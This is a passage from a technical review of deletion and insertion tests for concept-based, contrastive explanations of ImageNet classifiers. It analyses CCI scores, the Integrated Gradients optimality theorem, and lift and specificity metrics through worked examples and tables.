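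For deletion, De Santis and colleagues take the area under the curve of the target's logit. For insertion, they first subtract the logit with the concept removed. Since their insertion curve is the deletion curve in reverse, the insertion area equals the deletion area minus that logit. The raw deletion area depends partly on the starting logit, which varies between classes. They allow for this by comparing the concepts within each class and averaging the rank correlations. But with only three ranked concepts per ImageNet class, a random ranking would agree perfectly with the areas one time in six, so a high correlation for a few classes is weak evidence.

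### Normalising the height

Dividing each curve by its starting margin puts images on a common scale, but it exaggerates changes in close decisions. After three deletions in the CCI+ order, both example photographs have a margin of −1.5. Dividing by their starting margins of 1.8 and 0.3 gives −0.83 and −5, so the second photograph dominates the average. Division also flips the curve of any image that starts with a negative margin. Averaging the raw margins first and dividing once at the end is safer, though this doesn't help when the average starting margin is close to zero.

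Another option is to report an order's improvement over random as a share of the largest possible improvement. In the example, the lowest area any order can reach is −0.625, which is 1.525 below the random average of 0.9. The beagle-logit order is 0.575 below the random average, so it achieves 38% of the possible improvement. With ten concepts, the 1,024 subset margins are enough to find the best order even when effects interact. This measure doesn't depend on the starting margin, but it is unstable when all the orders give similar areas.

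The areas depend only on the order of the scores. To test the sizes of the scores as well, Fel and colleagues adapted a measure they call C-μFidelity. It deletes random sets of concepts and correlates the change in output with the sum of the deleted concepts' scores. Over all pairs of concepts in the example, the correlation with the fall in the margin is 1 for CCI and 0.30 for the contributions to the beagle logit. Unlike a deletion curve, the measure would detect scores that were in the right order but had a top score that was far too large.

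### Lift after a fixed number of deletions

People usually look at the first few concepts in an explanation, so testing only those is reasonable. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) does this for CLIP on images from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. It reports the average drop in the logit and the share of predictions that change after deleting the top concepts.

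| Concepts deleted | Average drop in logit | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.031 | 5.9% |
| 3 | 0.082 | 9.9% |
| 5 | 0.126 | 13.2% |
| 10 | 0.226 | 16.9% |

The researchers take the steady increase to confirm that the concepts causally affect the output. The increase does support this, but it is only weak evidence for the ranking, since deleting more concepts would usually have a larger effect in any order. The drop per concept is a better test of the ranking. The first concept lowers the logit by 0.031, and the sixth to tenth lower it by about 0.020 each, so the ranking seems to put stronger concepts first, but the difference is modest.

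Deletion lift deals with this by subtracting the effect of a comparison ranking. Visser and colleagues define it in words as the margin change in the expected direction under CCI minus the corresponding change under a random or class-wise ranking. They report it after deleting two of the ten concepts. As a formula,

L(k) = s × [D_CCI(k) − D_comparison(k)],

where s is −1 for CCI+, which should lower the margin, and +1 for CCI−, which should raise it. The starting margin cancels because both curves begin at the same point.

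In the example, the lift of CCI+ over the beagle-logit order is zero after two deletions, although CCI+ is the better ranking for the margin. CCI+ deletes the muzzle and then the ears, while the other order deletes the ears and then the muzzle. With additive effects, only the set of deleted concepts matters, so both margins are −1.2. The lift is 2.0 after one deletion and 1.8 after three. Reporting the lift at only one k can therefore hide a real difference, and a researcher who picked k after seeing the curves could also exaggerate the difference. Plotting the lift at every k avoids both problems. Adding up the lifts and dividing by r gives the difference between the two areas, here (2.0 + 0 + 1.8 + 0) / 4 = 0.95.

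CCI− has a lift of 4.2 over the beagle-logit order. CCI− deletes the coat and the tail, which raises the margin by 1.2, from 1.8 to 3.0. Most of the lift comes from the beagle-logit order, which lowers the margin by 3.0. This is expected, because that order starts with the strongest evidence for beagle, so its top concepts are not a sensible place to look for evidence for foxhound.

A more demanding comparison for CCI− would start with the concepts that matter least for beagle, at the bottom of the class-wise list. In the example these are the tail and the coat, the same two that CCI− deletes, so the lift would be zero. Visser and colleagues do not mention reversing the class-wise ranking. They found that CCI− in particular outperformed that ranking, and some of the advantage may come from this mismatch in direction.

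Random orders create a milder version of the same problem. Two random deletions in the example lower the margin by 0.9 on average, which reduces the lift of CCI+ from 3.0 to 2.1 and increases that of CCI− from 1.2 to 2.1. The two lifts are equal here only because two deletions are exactly half of the four concepts. The change under each ranking is therefore worth reporting as well as the difference.

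### Uncertainty across images and pairs

Averages over images can hide disagreement, so it helps to show the spread too. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* plots the full distribution of logit drops after 1, 3, 5 and 10 deletions. The whole distribution shifts towards larger drops with more deletions, so a few unusual images do not account for the averages. For class pairs, a similar plot of the lift would show how many images go against the average.

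Computing the lift for each image before averaging is more precise than comparing the error bands of two curves. The two example photographs start 1.5 apart, which widens the band around every curve but does not affect the lift. Two curves with overlapping error bands can therefore still differ reliably.

The number of classes usually matters more than the number of images. *FaCT* uses 400 images, eight from each of 50 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. Bhusal and colleagues use 10,000 images from ten classes. Suppose results have a standard deviation of 1 both between classes and between images of the same class. The variance of the average is then 1/50 + 1/400 = 0.0225 for the first design and 1/10 + 1/10,000 = 0.1001 for the second. The standard errors are 0.15 and 0.32, so the first design is about twice as precise for ImageNet as a whole, with a twenty-fifth of the images. The same reasoning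 applies to class pairs in a contrastive study, where adding new target classes will generally help more than adding photographs of the old ones.

An error bar is useful only if readers know what varied. Bhusal and colleagues give standard deviations over five runs, some as small as 0.001. These measure how much the result changes between runs, and they would stay small even if another ten classes gave very different scores. For a claim about class pairs in general, the interval should come from resampling whole target classes, as described in the discussion of shared classes. Repeating the concept extraction within each resample would also account for the instability of NMF, but would take much more computation.

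## Why the last layer can decide the result in advance

Most researchers who draw these curves cut the network just before its last layer, which computes each logit as a weighted sum of activations plus a constant. CCI then predicts the effect of every concept-space deletion exactly, so researchers know before running the test that no ranking can do better than CCI's.

### The score equals the effect of the deletion

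Let b_a and b_b be the constant terms of the two logits. As before, m_i = (θ_a − θ_b) · w_i is the amount that one unit of concept i adds to the margin. The rebuilt margin is

M̂(u) = b_a − b_b + Σ u_i m_i.

Its derivative with respect to u_i is m_i everywhere, so averaging the derivative along the path from the baseline changes nothing. With a zero baseline,

CCI_i = u_i m_i = u_i w_i · (θ_a − θ_b).

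Setting u_i to zero removes only this term from the sum. The margin falls by CCI_i no matter which concepts the researcher has already deleted, so the researcher can compute the whole deletion curve by subtracting scores from the starting margin, without running the head again. In the four-concept photograph, the muzzle's score is 2.5, so deleting it lowers the margin from 1.8 to −0.7.

The network that Visser and colleagues tested has a linear head. In a copy of its source code on Hugging Face, the last convolutional block is followed by a ReLU and then a standard classifier head. *Classifier head and layer factory* (Wightman, 2020) defines that head as average pooling, dropout and one linear layer with constant terms. Dropout does nothing during evaluation, and averaging is linear. The result therefore holds whether the concepts come from before or after the pooling, as long as they come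 from after the ReLU.

Some networks normalise the pooled activations before the linear layer, as another head in the same file does. Normalisation divides the activations by a measure of their spread, so deleting one concept rescales the others. If a researcher cut such a network right after the pooling, the scores would no longer predict the curve exactly.

### Why four methods share the best order

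Fel and colleagues proved in 2023 that four attribution methods give the best possible C-Deletion and C-Insertion curves for a single logit at this layer:

- Gradient-Input multiplies each concept coefficient by the derivative of the logit.
- Integrated Gradients averages the derivative along a path before multiplying.
- Occlusion deletes one concept and records how far the logit falls.
- RISE multiplies the coefficients by random numbers between 0 and 1, and averages the logit over draws that leave concept i whole.

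With a linear head and a zero baseline, the first three methods all give concept i a score of u_i w_i · θ_a, its contribution to the logit. RISE gives half that contribution plus a constant shared by all concepts, so it ranks them the same way.

The published proof uses matroids, structures from combinatorics in which always taking the largest remaining item gives the best total. Here, the logit with n concepts present is a constant plus their n contributions, so the n concepts with the largest contributions give the highest logit. The best set of n + 1 concepts is that same set plus the concept with the next largest contribution. Restoring concepts from largest to smallest contribution therefore gives the highest possible logit at every step, and deleting them in that order gives the lowest.

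"Optimal" here describes only the order. Any method that sorts the contributions correctly gets the same curves, even if its scores have the wrong sizes. Fel and colleagues also prove that the four methods get a correlation of 1 on C-μFidelity, which depends on the sizes. For RISE, this holds only if every random set contains the same number of concepts, because each deleted concept adds the common amount to the set's total score.

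Other methods can do worse. Saliency uses only the derivative and leaves out the coefficient, which measures how much of the concept the image contains. It ranks a concept with a derivative of 3 and a coefficient of 0.1 above one with a derivative of 1 and a coefficient of 2, although their contributions are 0.3 and 2. VarGrad scores each concept by how much its derivative varies when noise is added. With a linear head the derivative is constant, so every concept scores zero. A last-layer test can separate these two methods from the other four, but which methods will do better can be worked out algebraically before running it.

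The appendix contains a small error that does not affect the ranking or the theorem. It gives Integrated Gradients as half of the contribution because it differentiates the logit at αu with respect to u. This multiplies the slope by α, which averages one half along the path. Integrated Gradients uses the slope at αu without that factor. Halving the scores would also violate completeness, the property that they add up to the change in output from the baseline. In the four-concept example, they would add up to 0.9 instead of 1.8. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), which compares ways of penalising a model for relying on a concept, gives Integrated Gradients, Gradient-Input and deletion the same constant.

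### From one logit to the margin

The proof does not require θ_a to be the weights of a single class, so it also holds for θ_a − θ_b. This substitution turns the logit into the margin and the contributions into CCI scores. Deleting concepts from highest to lowest CCI therefore gives the lowest possible margin after every step, and deleting them in the reverse order gives the highest.

The guarantee also holds for averages over images. If Γ_i is the average of CCI_i over a set of images, deleting the same k concepts from every image lowers the average margin by the sum of their Γ_i, so ranking by Γ_i does at least as well on those images as any other shared order. Separate rankings for each image can do better, as in the two-photograph example. The deletion lift of CCI in concept space can therefore never be negative, either for a single class pair or on average over pairs.

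The theorem doesn't cover rankings by a concept's maximum score over images, though, when one order has to serve the whole class. *ConSim* (2025), which measures how effective concept explanations are, cites the theorem as its reason for choosing Gradient-Input, the simplest of the four methods, but scores each concept for a class by its maximum over images instead of its mean. A concept that contributes 5 to the logit in a tenth of the images would rank above one that contributes 1 in all of them, although deleting the second lowers the average logit twice as much.

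For a random comparison ranking, the lift of CCI+ follows directly from the scores:

L(k) = (sum of the k highest Γ_i) − (k / r) × (sum of all r values of Γ_i).

The lift is positive for any k below r unless all the scores are equal. Replacing the NMF concepts with ten random vectors would also produce unequal scores, and so a positive lift. A positive result in concept space is therefore not evidence that the concepts correspond to visual features.

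Visser and colleagues chose Integrated Gradients partly because of the optimality theorem, then presented deletion curves as evidence that CCI is faithful. Their concept-space curve follows from that theorem, so it isn't independent evidence. This isn't a defect in CCI. The algebra proves that the scores are exactly right about the rebuilt margin, which is stronger support than a curve could give, but for a narrower claim than faithfulness.

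The size of the lift over a class-wise ranking is still informative. If both rankings begin with the same two concepts, the lift after two deletions is zero, so a large lift shows that the rankings differ in ways that affect the margin. The lift is therefore relevant to Visser and colleagues' first claim, that contrastive scores add information to class-wise ones, but it can't test their second, that the scores correspond to meaningful model behaviour.

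Adding an insertion curve doesn't help either. When effects are additive, the deletion and insertion margins for any order sum to the same total, so the order with the smallest deletion area also has the largest insertion area.

*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) measures two errors. Additivity error is the gap between the sum of the attributions and the rebuilt model's output, and attribution error is the gap between that sum and the original model's output. With a linear head, the additivity error is zero, so all of the attribution error comes from rebuilding the activation.

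Concept-space curves can't detect that error. In the earlier example, the beagle basis has no vector for a foxhound feature. The two concepts have CCI scores of 3 and 0, and deleting them moves the rebuilt margin from 3 to 0 exactly as predicted, even though the classifier's true margin is −1.

### Tests that CCI can fail

The table assumes a linear head except in its last row. It shows which versions of the deletion test leave the outcome open.

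| Version of the test | Can another ranking beat CCI? |
|---|---|
| Coefficients set to zero, margin averaged over the ranking images | No |
| The same, but subtracting u_i w_i from the original activation | No |
| Probability of beagle among the two breeds only, one ranking per image | No |
| The same probability, one ranking shared by all images | Yes |
| Concepts projected out of the original activation | Yes, if the CAVs overlap |
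| Ranking and curve from different images | Yes, but the signs can't be wrong |
| Probability or accuracy over all 1,000 classes | Yes |
| Concepts from an earlier layer | Yes |

The versions of the test that CCI can't fail are still useful for checking code. If another ranking beats CCI in one of them, the code has a bug.

Projection can reverse the order of two concepts. For example, two CAVs of length 1 might have a cosine of 0.6 and coefficients of 1 and 4, and raise the margin by 1 and 0.5 per unit. Their CCI scores are 1 and 2, so CCI deletes the second concept first. Projecting it out removes 4.6 units along its direction and lowers the margin from 3 to 0.7. Projecting out the first concept would remove 3.4 units along its direction and lower the margin to −0.4. CCI's first deletion therefore lowers the margin less than the alternative, even though its scores are correct for the coefficients.

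Even here, part of the outcome is fixed. Neither the activation nor the CAV has negative entries, so their dot product can't be negative. Projecting out a single concept therefore can't raise the margin if the concept's score is positive, or lower it if the score is negative. This isn't guaranteed with two or more concepts, though the theorem would apply again if the CAVs were all at right angles to each other.

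Visser and colleagues introduced projection to avoid the rebuilding error. But that error is orthogonal to the CAV of every concept with a positive coefficient, so projecting those concepts out changes the margin by the same amount whether one starts from the original activation or the rebuilt one. Projection improves the curve by starting it from the true margin, but the curve's steps mostly test whether overlap between the CAVs upsets the ranking. Visser and colleagues' average over 202 class pairs uses projection after two deletions, so the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

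New images provide only a limited test, because the effect per unit, m_i, depends only on the head's weights and the CAV and is therefore the same for every image. Only the average coefficients can change. New images may therefore show that the muzzle doesn't belong at the top of the ranking, but they can't show that it favours foxhound.

Replacing each coefficient with its average over the same images, instead of with zero, makes the increases and decreases in the margin cancel, so the average margin stays flat under every ranking. A researcher who prefers averages to zeros has to look at the changes in individual images or take the averages from other images.

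*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) shows that if an output is an increasing function of a sum of separate contributions, Integrated Gradients still finds the best order. The probability of beagle, computed over the two breeds alone, is an increasing function of the margin, so using this probability instead of the margin doesn't change which ranking is best for a single image.

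When images share a ranking, the average of this probability over them is not decided in advance. Suppose every image has a margin of 1. Concept A contributes 5 to half of the images and nothing to the rest, and concept B contributes 2 to all of them. CCI ranks A first, with an average of 2.5. Deleting A lowers the average two-class probability of beagle from 0.73 to 0.37, while deleting B lowers it to 0.27. Deleting B also reverses the classifier's preference on every image, while deleting A reverses it on only half. The share of images on which the margin changes sign is therefore a real test of a shared ranking.

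CCI can also lose when the metric is probability or accuracy over all 1,000 classes, but such a loss may only mean that deleting a concept raised the score of a third class. A researcher can keep the margin as the metric and still have a test that CCI could fail by moving to an earlier layer.

### What changes at earlier layers

Between an earlier layer and the logits, the network has nonlinear steps, so a concept's effect can depend on which others are present. Suppose the ears and muzzle can replace each other, as in an earlier example, and the tail contributes separately. With all three coefficients equal to 1, let the margin be

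M̂ = 2 × min(1, ears + muzzle) + 0.5 × tail = 2.5.

Methods that agreed at the last layer now give different scores. The table also includes single insertion, which measures how much the margin rises when one concept is added to an empty baseline.

| Method | Ears | Muzzle | Tail | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gradient-Input | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
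| Single insertion | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

Integrated Gradients deletes the ears, the muzzle and then the tail, giving margins of 2.5, 2.5, 0.5 and 0. Occlusion deletes the tail first, giving margins of 2.5, 2.0, 2.0 and 0. Occlusion is better after one deletion and Integrated Gradients after two, and no order is best at both points. The deletion areas are 1.42 for Integrated Gradients and 1.75 for occlusion. The insertion and deletion areas for the Integrated Gradients order add up to 3.17 instead of 2.5, so insertion is informative again too.

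In 2023, Fel and colleagues compared eight attribution methods on concepts from four successive blocks of a ResNet50. They found that the later blocks scored better on C-Deletion, C-Insertion and C-μFidelity, and took this as a reason to prefer the end of the network. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) still uses NMF at the penultimate layer with Integrated Gradients.

The comparison supports that choice less strongly than it appears to. At the last layer, the theorem guarantees that four of the methods put the concepts in the best possible order, so their good scores there partly result from the linear head. Each block also has its own concept basis and reconstruction error. If reconstruction lowers the logit before any concept is deleted, the area under the deletion curve shrinks, which C-Deletion counts as an improvement. The results therefore show which layer scores best on these measures,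 but concepts may explain the decision better at another layer.

*From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) applies the same test between two layers inside a network. The researchers set concept coefficients in one layer to zero and measure how closely the activation in a later layer still lines up with a chosen concept there. Integrated Gradients consistently gave a steeper fall in deletion and a steeper rise in insertion than the other methods tested. Unlike outperforming other methods at the last layer, this result was not guaranteed, so it is better evidence for the method. However, the experiment concerns the link between concepts, and a test on class pairs would still have to measure the margin.

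A loss at an earlier layer is harder to interpret than a win. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* also studies the Shapley value, which averages a feature's effect over all the orders in which the features could be added. Ranking features by Shapley value gives the largest insertion area when they contribute separately, but not always when they interact. The paper gives a three-feature example in which swapping the second and third features in the Shapley order increases the area. It does not treat this as an error in either the Shapley value or the area, because they measure different things. If CCI loses narrowly at an earlier layer, a researcher should therefore look for interacting concepts before concluding that the scores are wrong.

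## Results on ImageNet

The evidence on class pairs comes mainly from Visser and colleagues, who drew full deletion curves for beagle over English foxhound and then measured deletion lift across 202 pairs. The other ImageNet studies below use curves for one class at a time, so they provide only indirect evidence about class pairs.

### Beagle over English foxhound

Two of the ten concepts in the beagle basis show what a contrastive score adds. Concept 9 is important for the beagle logit but much less so for the margin over foxhound. Concept 2 matters more for the margin than for the beagle logit, and its strongly negative score means it is evidence for foxhound.

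Visser and colleagues deleted the concepts in concept space and by projection. They report that concepts ranked by positive CCI preserve or raise the beagle margin, while those ranked by negative CCI move it towards foxhound. The class-wise order does not produce this pattern. The curves also change direction, as expected for a signed ranking.

The paper's labels are somewhat ambiguous. "CCI+" could mean that the concepts with the most positive scores are removed first or last. The description of the curves fits removing them last, because removing the best evidence for beagle should lower the margin. The name "deletion lift" and the definition of the intervention, which removes the selected concepts, fit removing them first.

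For the beagle curves, the choice only swaps two labels, because keeping the three highest-scoring concepts is the same as removing the seven lowest-scoring ones. Either way, the margin moves away from the breed whose evidence was removed.

The choice doesn't affect the lift in concept space either. Let C_S be the total CCI of the two concepts that CCI+ selects, C_T the total for the two that the comparison ranking selects, M̂ the rebuilt margin and B the margin with no concepts. With a linear head, the lift is

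- if the selected concepts are removed: (M̂ − C_T) − (M̂ − C_S) = C_S − C_T
- if only the selected concepts are kept: (B + C_S) − (B + C_T) = C_S − C_T.

With projection, removing two concepts and keeping two can give different results, because removing two means projecting out two directions and keeping two means projecting out eight overlapping ones. The result for 202 pairs uses projection, so it matters which reading is correct. Removal seems the more likely reading, but the published code would be more reliable than the text for checking this.

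### Lift across 202 pairs

Visser and colleagues plot the lift after two concepts but report only its sign in the text. It is positive against a random order and, especially for CCI−, against the class-wise order. Since the algebra of the last layer doesn't guarantee a positive lift under projection, the result is some evidence that overlap between the concept vectors does not ruin the ranking. The sign alone doesn't show how much the choice of ranking matters, though, since a lift of 0.1 would be positive but negligible next to a starting margin of 5.

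CCI− gains some of its advantage over the class-wise order because that order starts with the evidence for beagle. With a distant foil, this can account for the whole lift. In the earlier fire engine example, ears, coat and muzzle add 5, 2 and 1 to the margin, so none of them favours fire engine. CCI− deletes the muzzle first and the margin falls from 8 to 7, while the class-wise order deletes the ears first and the margin falls to 3. The lift is 4 in favour of CCI−, even though the margin moved in the wrong direction under both orders. CCI+ and the class-wise order both delete the ears first, so the lift of CCI+ is zero.

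A sample with many distant pairs would therefore produce the reported pattern even if CCI found no evidence for any foil. The raw change in margin would show whether CCI found such evidence. If deleting the two lowest-scoring concepts raises the margin above its starting value on most pairs, CCI− has found evidence for the foils.

The target-class bases make that harder, since they may lack vectors for features that only the foil has. A foil-class basis would test this end of the ranking more fairly, but Visser and colleagues use only target-class bases and a single network.

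Because this network's head is linear, each score is exactly the effect of subtracting that concept's contribution, so their caution about the absolute size of the scores is too broad. It does apply to the total of the scores and to projection.

The lack of insertion curves matters little for the beagle pair, as explained earlier. It matters more for the 202 pairs if the selected concepts were removed, because a lift after projecting out two concepts doesn't show what effect two concepts have on their own. Measuring the margin with only the top two directions restored would show that effect.

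### An easy foil and a hard one

Visser and colleagues split the beagle scores into P, the part for the target, and Q, the part for the foil. They used two foils, English foxhound and Rhodesian ridgeback. The network often confuses beagle with English foxhound, and less often with Rhodesian ridgeback.

With foxhound as the foil, several important concepts have a large positive P and a large negative Q. They raise both logits, so their effects partly cancel in the margin, which suggests that they respond to features of hounds or dogs in general. With ridgeback as the foil, more concepts clearly favour beagle. Some raise the beagle logit and barely change the ridgeback logit, and some slightly lower the ridgeback logit. Concept 9 raises both logits in each comparison, but it raises the beagle logit more, and the difference is larger with ridgeback.

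If both comparisons use the same beagle images, P is the same in both because it doesn't involve the foil, so they differ only in Q. The comparison therefore shows that deleting beagle concepts would lower the foxhound logit more than the ridgeback logit.

Visser and colleagues suggest that the network may confuse the breeds partly because it has fewer concepts to tell them apart. Part of this follows from completeness, since a pair with narrow margins must have a smaller total score than a pair with wide ones. If the average margin were 2 over foxhound and 8 over ridgeback, and the baseline margins were zero, the scores would have to add up to roughly 2 and 8 whatever the concepts were.

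However, the logits don't determine how much each concept contributes to each class. Logits of 6 for beagle and 5 for foxhound could come from ears that add 6 to beagle only and a coat that adds 5 to foxhound only. They could also come from ears that add 4 to both and a coat that adds 2 to beagle and 1 to foxhound. The margin is 1 in both cases, but only the second network relies on evidence shared by the two classes. Visser and colleagues found something closer to the second case.

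Two foils for one target are too few to support a general claim about confusion. The 202 pairs would allow a better test. One could compute what share of P an opposite Q cancels in each pair, and check whether that share predicts the confusion rate among pairs with similar average margins.

### Specificity in the WordNet tree

The last experiment asks whether the top contrastive concepts affect the chosen pair more than they affect a broad group, such as dogs. For 12 target classes from different parts of the tree, Visser and colleagues moved the foil progressively farther from the target. For each pair they intervened on the two top-ranked concepts and computed

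specificity = Δ_fine / (Δ_fine + Δ_group + ε).

Δ_fine is the absolute change in the logit margin, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Δ_group is the absolute change in the group margin, Z_G − Z_rest, where Z_G and Z_rest are log Σ exp(z_k) over the classes in the group and over all other classes. The group margin is the classifier's log odds for the group. For dogs, it is the log of the ratio of the total probability of all dog classes to the total probability of all other classes.

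A specificity near 0.5 means that the intervention changed the pair and the group by similar amounts. For beagle over foxhound, specificity was lower when the group was dogs or carnivores, so the concepts that separate the breeds also carry evidence for dogs in general. Specificity tended to rise as the foil moved farther away and as the reference group broadened. Kendall's τ, which measures how well two rankings agree, was positive in all 12 sweeps. If the sweeps were independent and there was no trend, this would happen about once in 4,096 attempts, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

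The rise with foil distance doesn't require contrastive scores, though. Suppose the two most important concepts for beagle together add 6 to the beagle logit, 5 to foxhound, 3 to tabby cat and nothing to fire engine, and deleting them changes the dog log odds by 4.

| Foil | Change in margin | Specificity for dogs |
|---|---|---|
| English foxhound | 1 | 1 / 5 = 0.20 |
| Tabby cat | 3 | 3 / 7 = 0.43 |
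| Fire engine | 6 | 6 / 10 = 0.60 |

The concepts are the same in every row, so a ranking for beagle alone would produce the same rise. The trend shows that distant classes share less evidence, which agrees with the comparison of foxhound and ridgeback and extends it to other targets. Repeating the sweeps with class-wise concepts would show whether the contrastive ranking adds anything.

The rise in specificity with broader groups is harder to predict. If each group's score is its highest logit, the scores might be 12 for dogs, 9 for other organisms and 5 for objects. Suppose deleting two concepts lowers the dog score to 6 and leaves the object score at 5. If the score for other organisms falls only to 8.5, the dog log odds fall by 5.5 and the organism log odds by 3.5, so specificity rises with the broader group. If it also falls to 6, the log odds fall by 3 and 6 respectively, and specificity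 falls. We can therefore learn something from the observed rise about how this network distributes its evidence.

Specificity uses absolute changes, so it can't test the signs of the scores. Deleting evidence for beagle would give the same value whether the margin fell by 3 or rose by 3. The ratio can also be high when both changes are too small to matter. For example, changes of 0.02 and 0.01 give 0.67.

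### Visual-TCAV's curves

De Santis and colleagues tested 49 concept-class pairs, using 200 images for each. They tested three ImageNet classifiers and a fourth network that they had trained to classify gender in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. People chose the concepts in advance, such as "striped" for zebra or "dimples" for golf ball. Each test gradually removed one concept from the last layer studied and recorded the logit of the paired class.

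The table groups the concepts by their attribution rank within each class. The last column is the deletion area minus the insertion area, which equals the average logit after the concept is removed.

| Network | Rank | Deletion area | Insertion area | Logit after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50V2 | 1 | 14.23 | 4.23 | 10.00 |
| | 2 | 18.37 | 0.49 | 17.88 |
| | 3 | 18.87 | 0.02 | 18.85 |
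| InceptionV3 | 1 | 11.00 | 2.16 | 8.84 |
| | 2 | 12.10 | 1.12 | 10.98 |
| | 3 | 12.96 | 0.27 | 12.69 |
| VGG16 | 1 | 9.68 | 1.50 | 8.18 |
| | 2 | 10.32 | 0.91 | 9.41 |
| | 3 | 10.75 | 0.46 | 10.29 |
| ResNet50V2 (CelebA) | 1 | 5.87 | 2.23 | 3.64 |
| | 2 | 8.70 | −0.07 | 8.77 |

If a curve is a straight line from a starting logit z₀ to a final logit z₁, its deletion area is (z₀ + z₁)/2 and its insertion area is (z₀ − z₁)/2. The two areas add up to z₀, and twice the insertion area is the total drop in the logit. For the ImageNet ResNet50V2, the sums for the top three concepts are 18.5, 18.9 and 18.9, which are nearly equal, as they should be if the curves are close to straight and the images are similar. By this estimate, removing the top concept lowers the logit by about 8.5, the second by about 1, and the third by almost nothing. On VGG16 the drops are about 3.0, 1.8 and 0.9, so the concepts'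 effects are much closer in size.

The average order is right on all four networks. The average rank correlation within classes is 1.00 for every network except InceptionV3, where it is 0.75.

With three concepts and no ties, this correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. Swapping two neighbouring concepts in the right order lowers it from 1 to 0.5. An average of 0.75 would result if half the classes had the right order and the other half had one such swap. The CelebA classes have two concepts each, so a random order would be correct half the time.

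Perfect agreement across several classes is less likely to be luck, since random rankings would order three concepts correctly in all four classes only once in 1,296 attempts. But the choice of concepts can make the task easy. Stripes are so prominent on a zebra that any reasonable method should rank them above a minor feature, and the large gap between the first two ranks on ResNet50V2 suggests that many classes were similarly easy. Ranking ten concepts of similar strength would be a harder test.

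The attribution and the deletion also use the same concept vector. If the vector for "striped" responds partly to savanna, both will attribute the savanna's effect to stripes, and their results will still match. De Santis and colleagues check their attributions separately on networks with known answers, and a later section describes this check.

On CelebA, removing the second-ranked concept slightly raised the average logit, so its insertion area is negative. Visual-TCAV cannot represent this effect because it discards negative contributions. Discarding them loses little information for a single class, but for a class pair, evidence against the target is half of what the scores should describe.

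### Concept bases fitted to one class

Bhusal and colleagues compared FACE with CRAFT and ICE, using 25 concepts per class and only images that the networks classified correctly. They measured accuracy as the output, and higher is better for both the insertion and deletion scores.

| Method | ResNet-34 insertion | ResNet-34 deletion | MobileNetV2 insertion | MobileNetV2 deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
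| ICE | 0.908 | 0.484 | 0.916 | 0.346 |
| CRAFT | 0.932 | 0.752 | 0.886 | 0.646 |
| FACE | 0.969 | 0.891 | 0.974 | 0.882 |

FACE has the best score in every column. The insertion scores are all close to 0.98, the maximum the formula allows with 25 concepts, so they hardly separate the methods. On ResNet-34, ICE needs only about one and a half more concepts than FACE before accuracy recovers. The deletion scores separate the methods much better. If every image starts out correct, FACE's score of 0.891 means that the prediction stays correct for about 1.8 deletions on average, compared with 5.4 for CRAFT and 12.4 for ICE. On MobileNetV2, ICE does better than CRAFT on insertion but much worse on deletion, so their ranking depends on which score a study reports.

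FACE's insertion score equals the score one would get if the top concept alone restored 72% of the predictions and two concepts restored all of them. A single concept apparently restores most of the predictions. Bhusal and colleagues consider this an advantage because explanations with a few dominant concepts are simpler. FACE also scores highest on their measure of concentration.

However, concentration can be misleading. If one vector in a basis were the average activation of all beagle photographs and the other 24 were negligible, inserting that vector would restore nearly every prediction and deleting it would destroy them, so both scores would be close to their maximum. Yet the explanation would be only that the image looks like a beagle. Nothing suggests that FACE's concepts are this extreme, but we couldn't tell from the two scores if they were. Bhusal and colleagues acknowledge that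 they haven't tested whether people understand the concepts.

The table also compares concept bases as much as rankings, because each method uses its own concepts. CRAFT's reconstructed activations kept only 40% of the correct predictions for "train" on ResNet-34. If the deletion curve starts from the reconstructed activation, accuracy for that class can fall by at most 40 percentage points, which limits the score to about 0.38 however well the concepts are ranked. FACE kept all the correct predictions in the same check, so its accuracy could fall further. Part of FACE's lead may therefore come from better reconstruction, which is a real advantage but separate from ranking the concepts well.

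FACE's results also depend on the strength of its penalty, which Bhusal and colleagues varied from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10¹⁵. A small penalty of about 10⁻⁵ improved both scores on ImageNet, while values of 1,000 or more sharply reduced them and made the rebuilt predictions less accurate. Anyone applying FACE to a new dataset has to tune the penalty, preferably on images not used for the final curves.

### Concepts shared by all classes

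*FaCT* keeps the concepts fixed and changes only how they are ranked, so its comparison better isolates the effect of ranking. The model rebuilds activations with a sparse autoencoder that has 8,192 or 16,384 concepts for all of ImageNet, and the later layers receive only the rebuilt version. The concepts are therefore part of the classifier, so rebuilding introduces no mismatch between the explanation and the model. This requires modifying the network, which lowers accuracy by less than three percentage points.

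The later layers multiply the concept coefficients by weights that depend on the input. For a given image, this splits the logit exactly into contributions from each concept. But deleting a concept changes the weights on the others, so a concept's contribution need not equal the effect of deleting it. These scores could therefore fail the test, unlike the CCI scores at a linear last layer.

On both DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50, deleting concepts in order of contribution lowered the top logit and the overall accuracy more steeply than deleting them in order of Saliency or Sobol indices. The gap was wider at earlier layers. *FaCT* presents these results as curves and does not report the areas under them.

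The two comparison methods were fairly weak, though. Saliency ignores how much of a concept the image contains. Sobol indices need many samples, but the large number of concepts limited the researchers to four sampling designs, where CRAFT uses 32. Even four took more than 32,000 forward passes per image. Some of the Sobol ranking's poor performance may therefore be sampling noise. Integrated Gradients would have been a stronger comparison.

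Deleting the always-on concepts caused the steepest drops. The researchers think these concepts represent average features, which the autoencoder needs for every image because it has no constant term to hold them. The contribution scores correctly ranked these concepts near the top. However, a feature common to all images would usually be a poor explanation of a contrast between two classes, even if deleting it moved the margin. Excluding such concepts, as the researchers did in their second test, is therefore especially sensible for class pairs.

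A shared basis also allows a direct comparison of two logits. In one example from *FaCT*, DenseNet-121 classified a basketball photograph as volleyball. Concepts for a ball, jerseys, a person in a sports shirt and limbs contributed to both logits. A fifth concept contributed only to the volleyball logit, and a sixth only to the basketball logit. CRAFT's separate bases for the two classes each included a concept resembling a floor, with no indication that the two concepts were the same feature.

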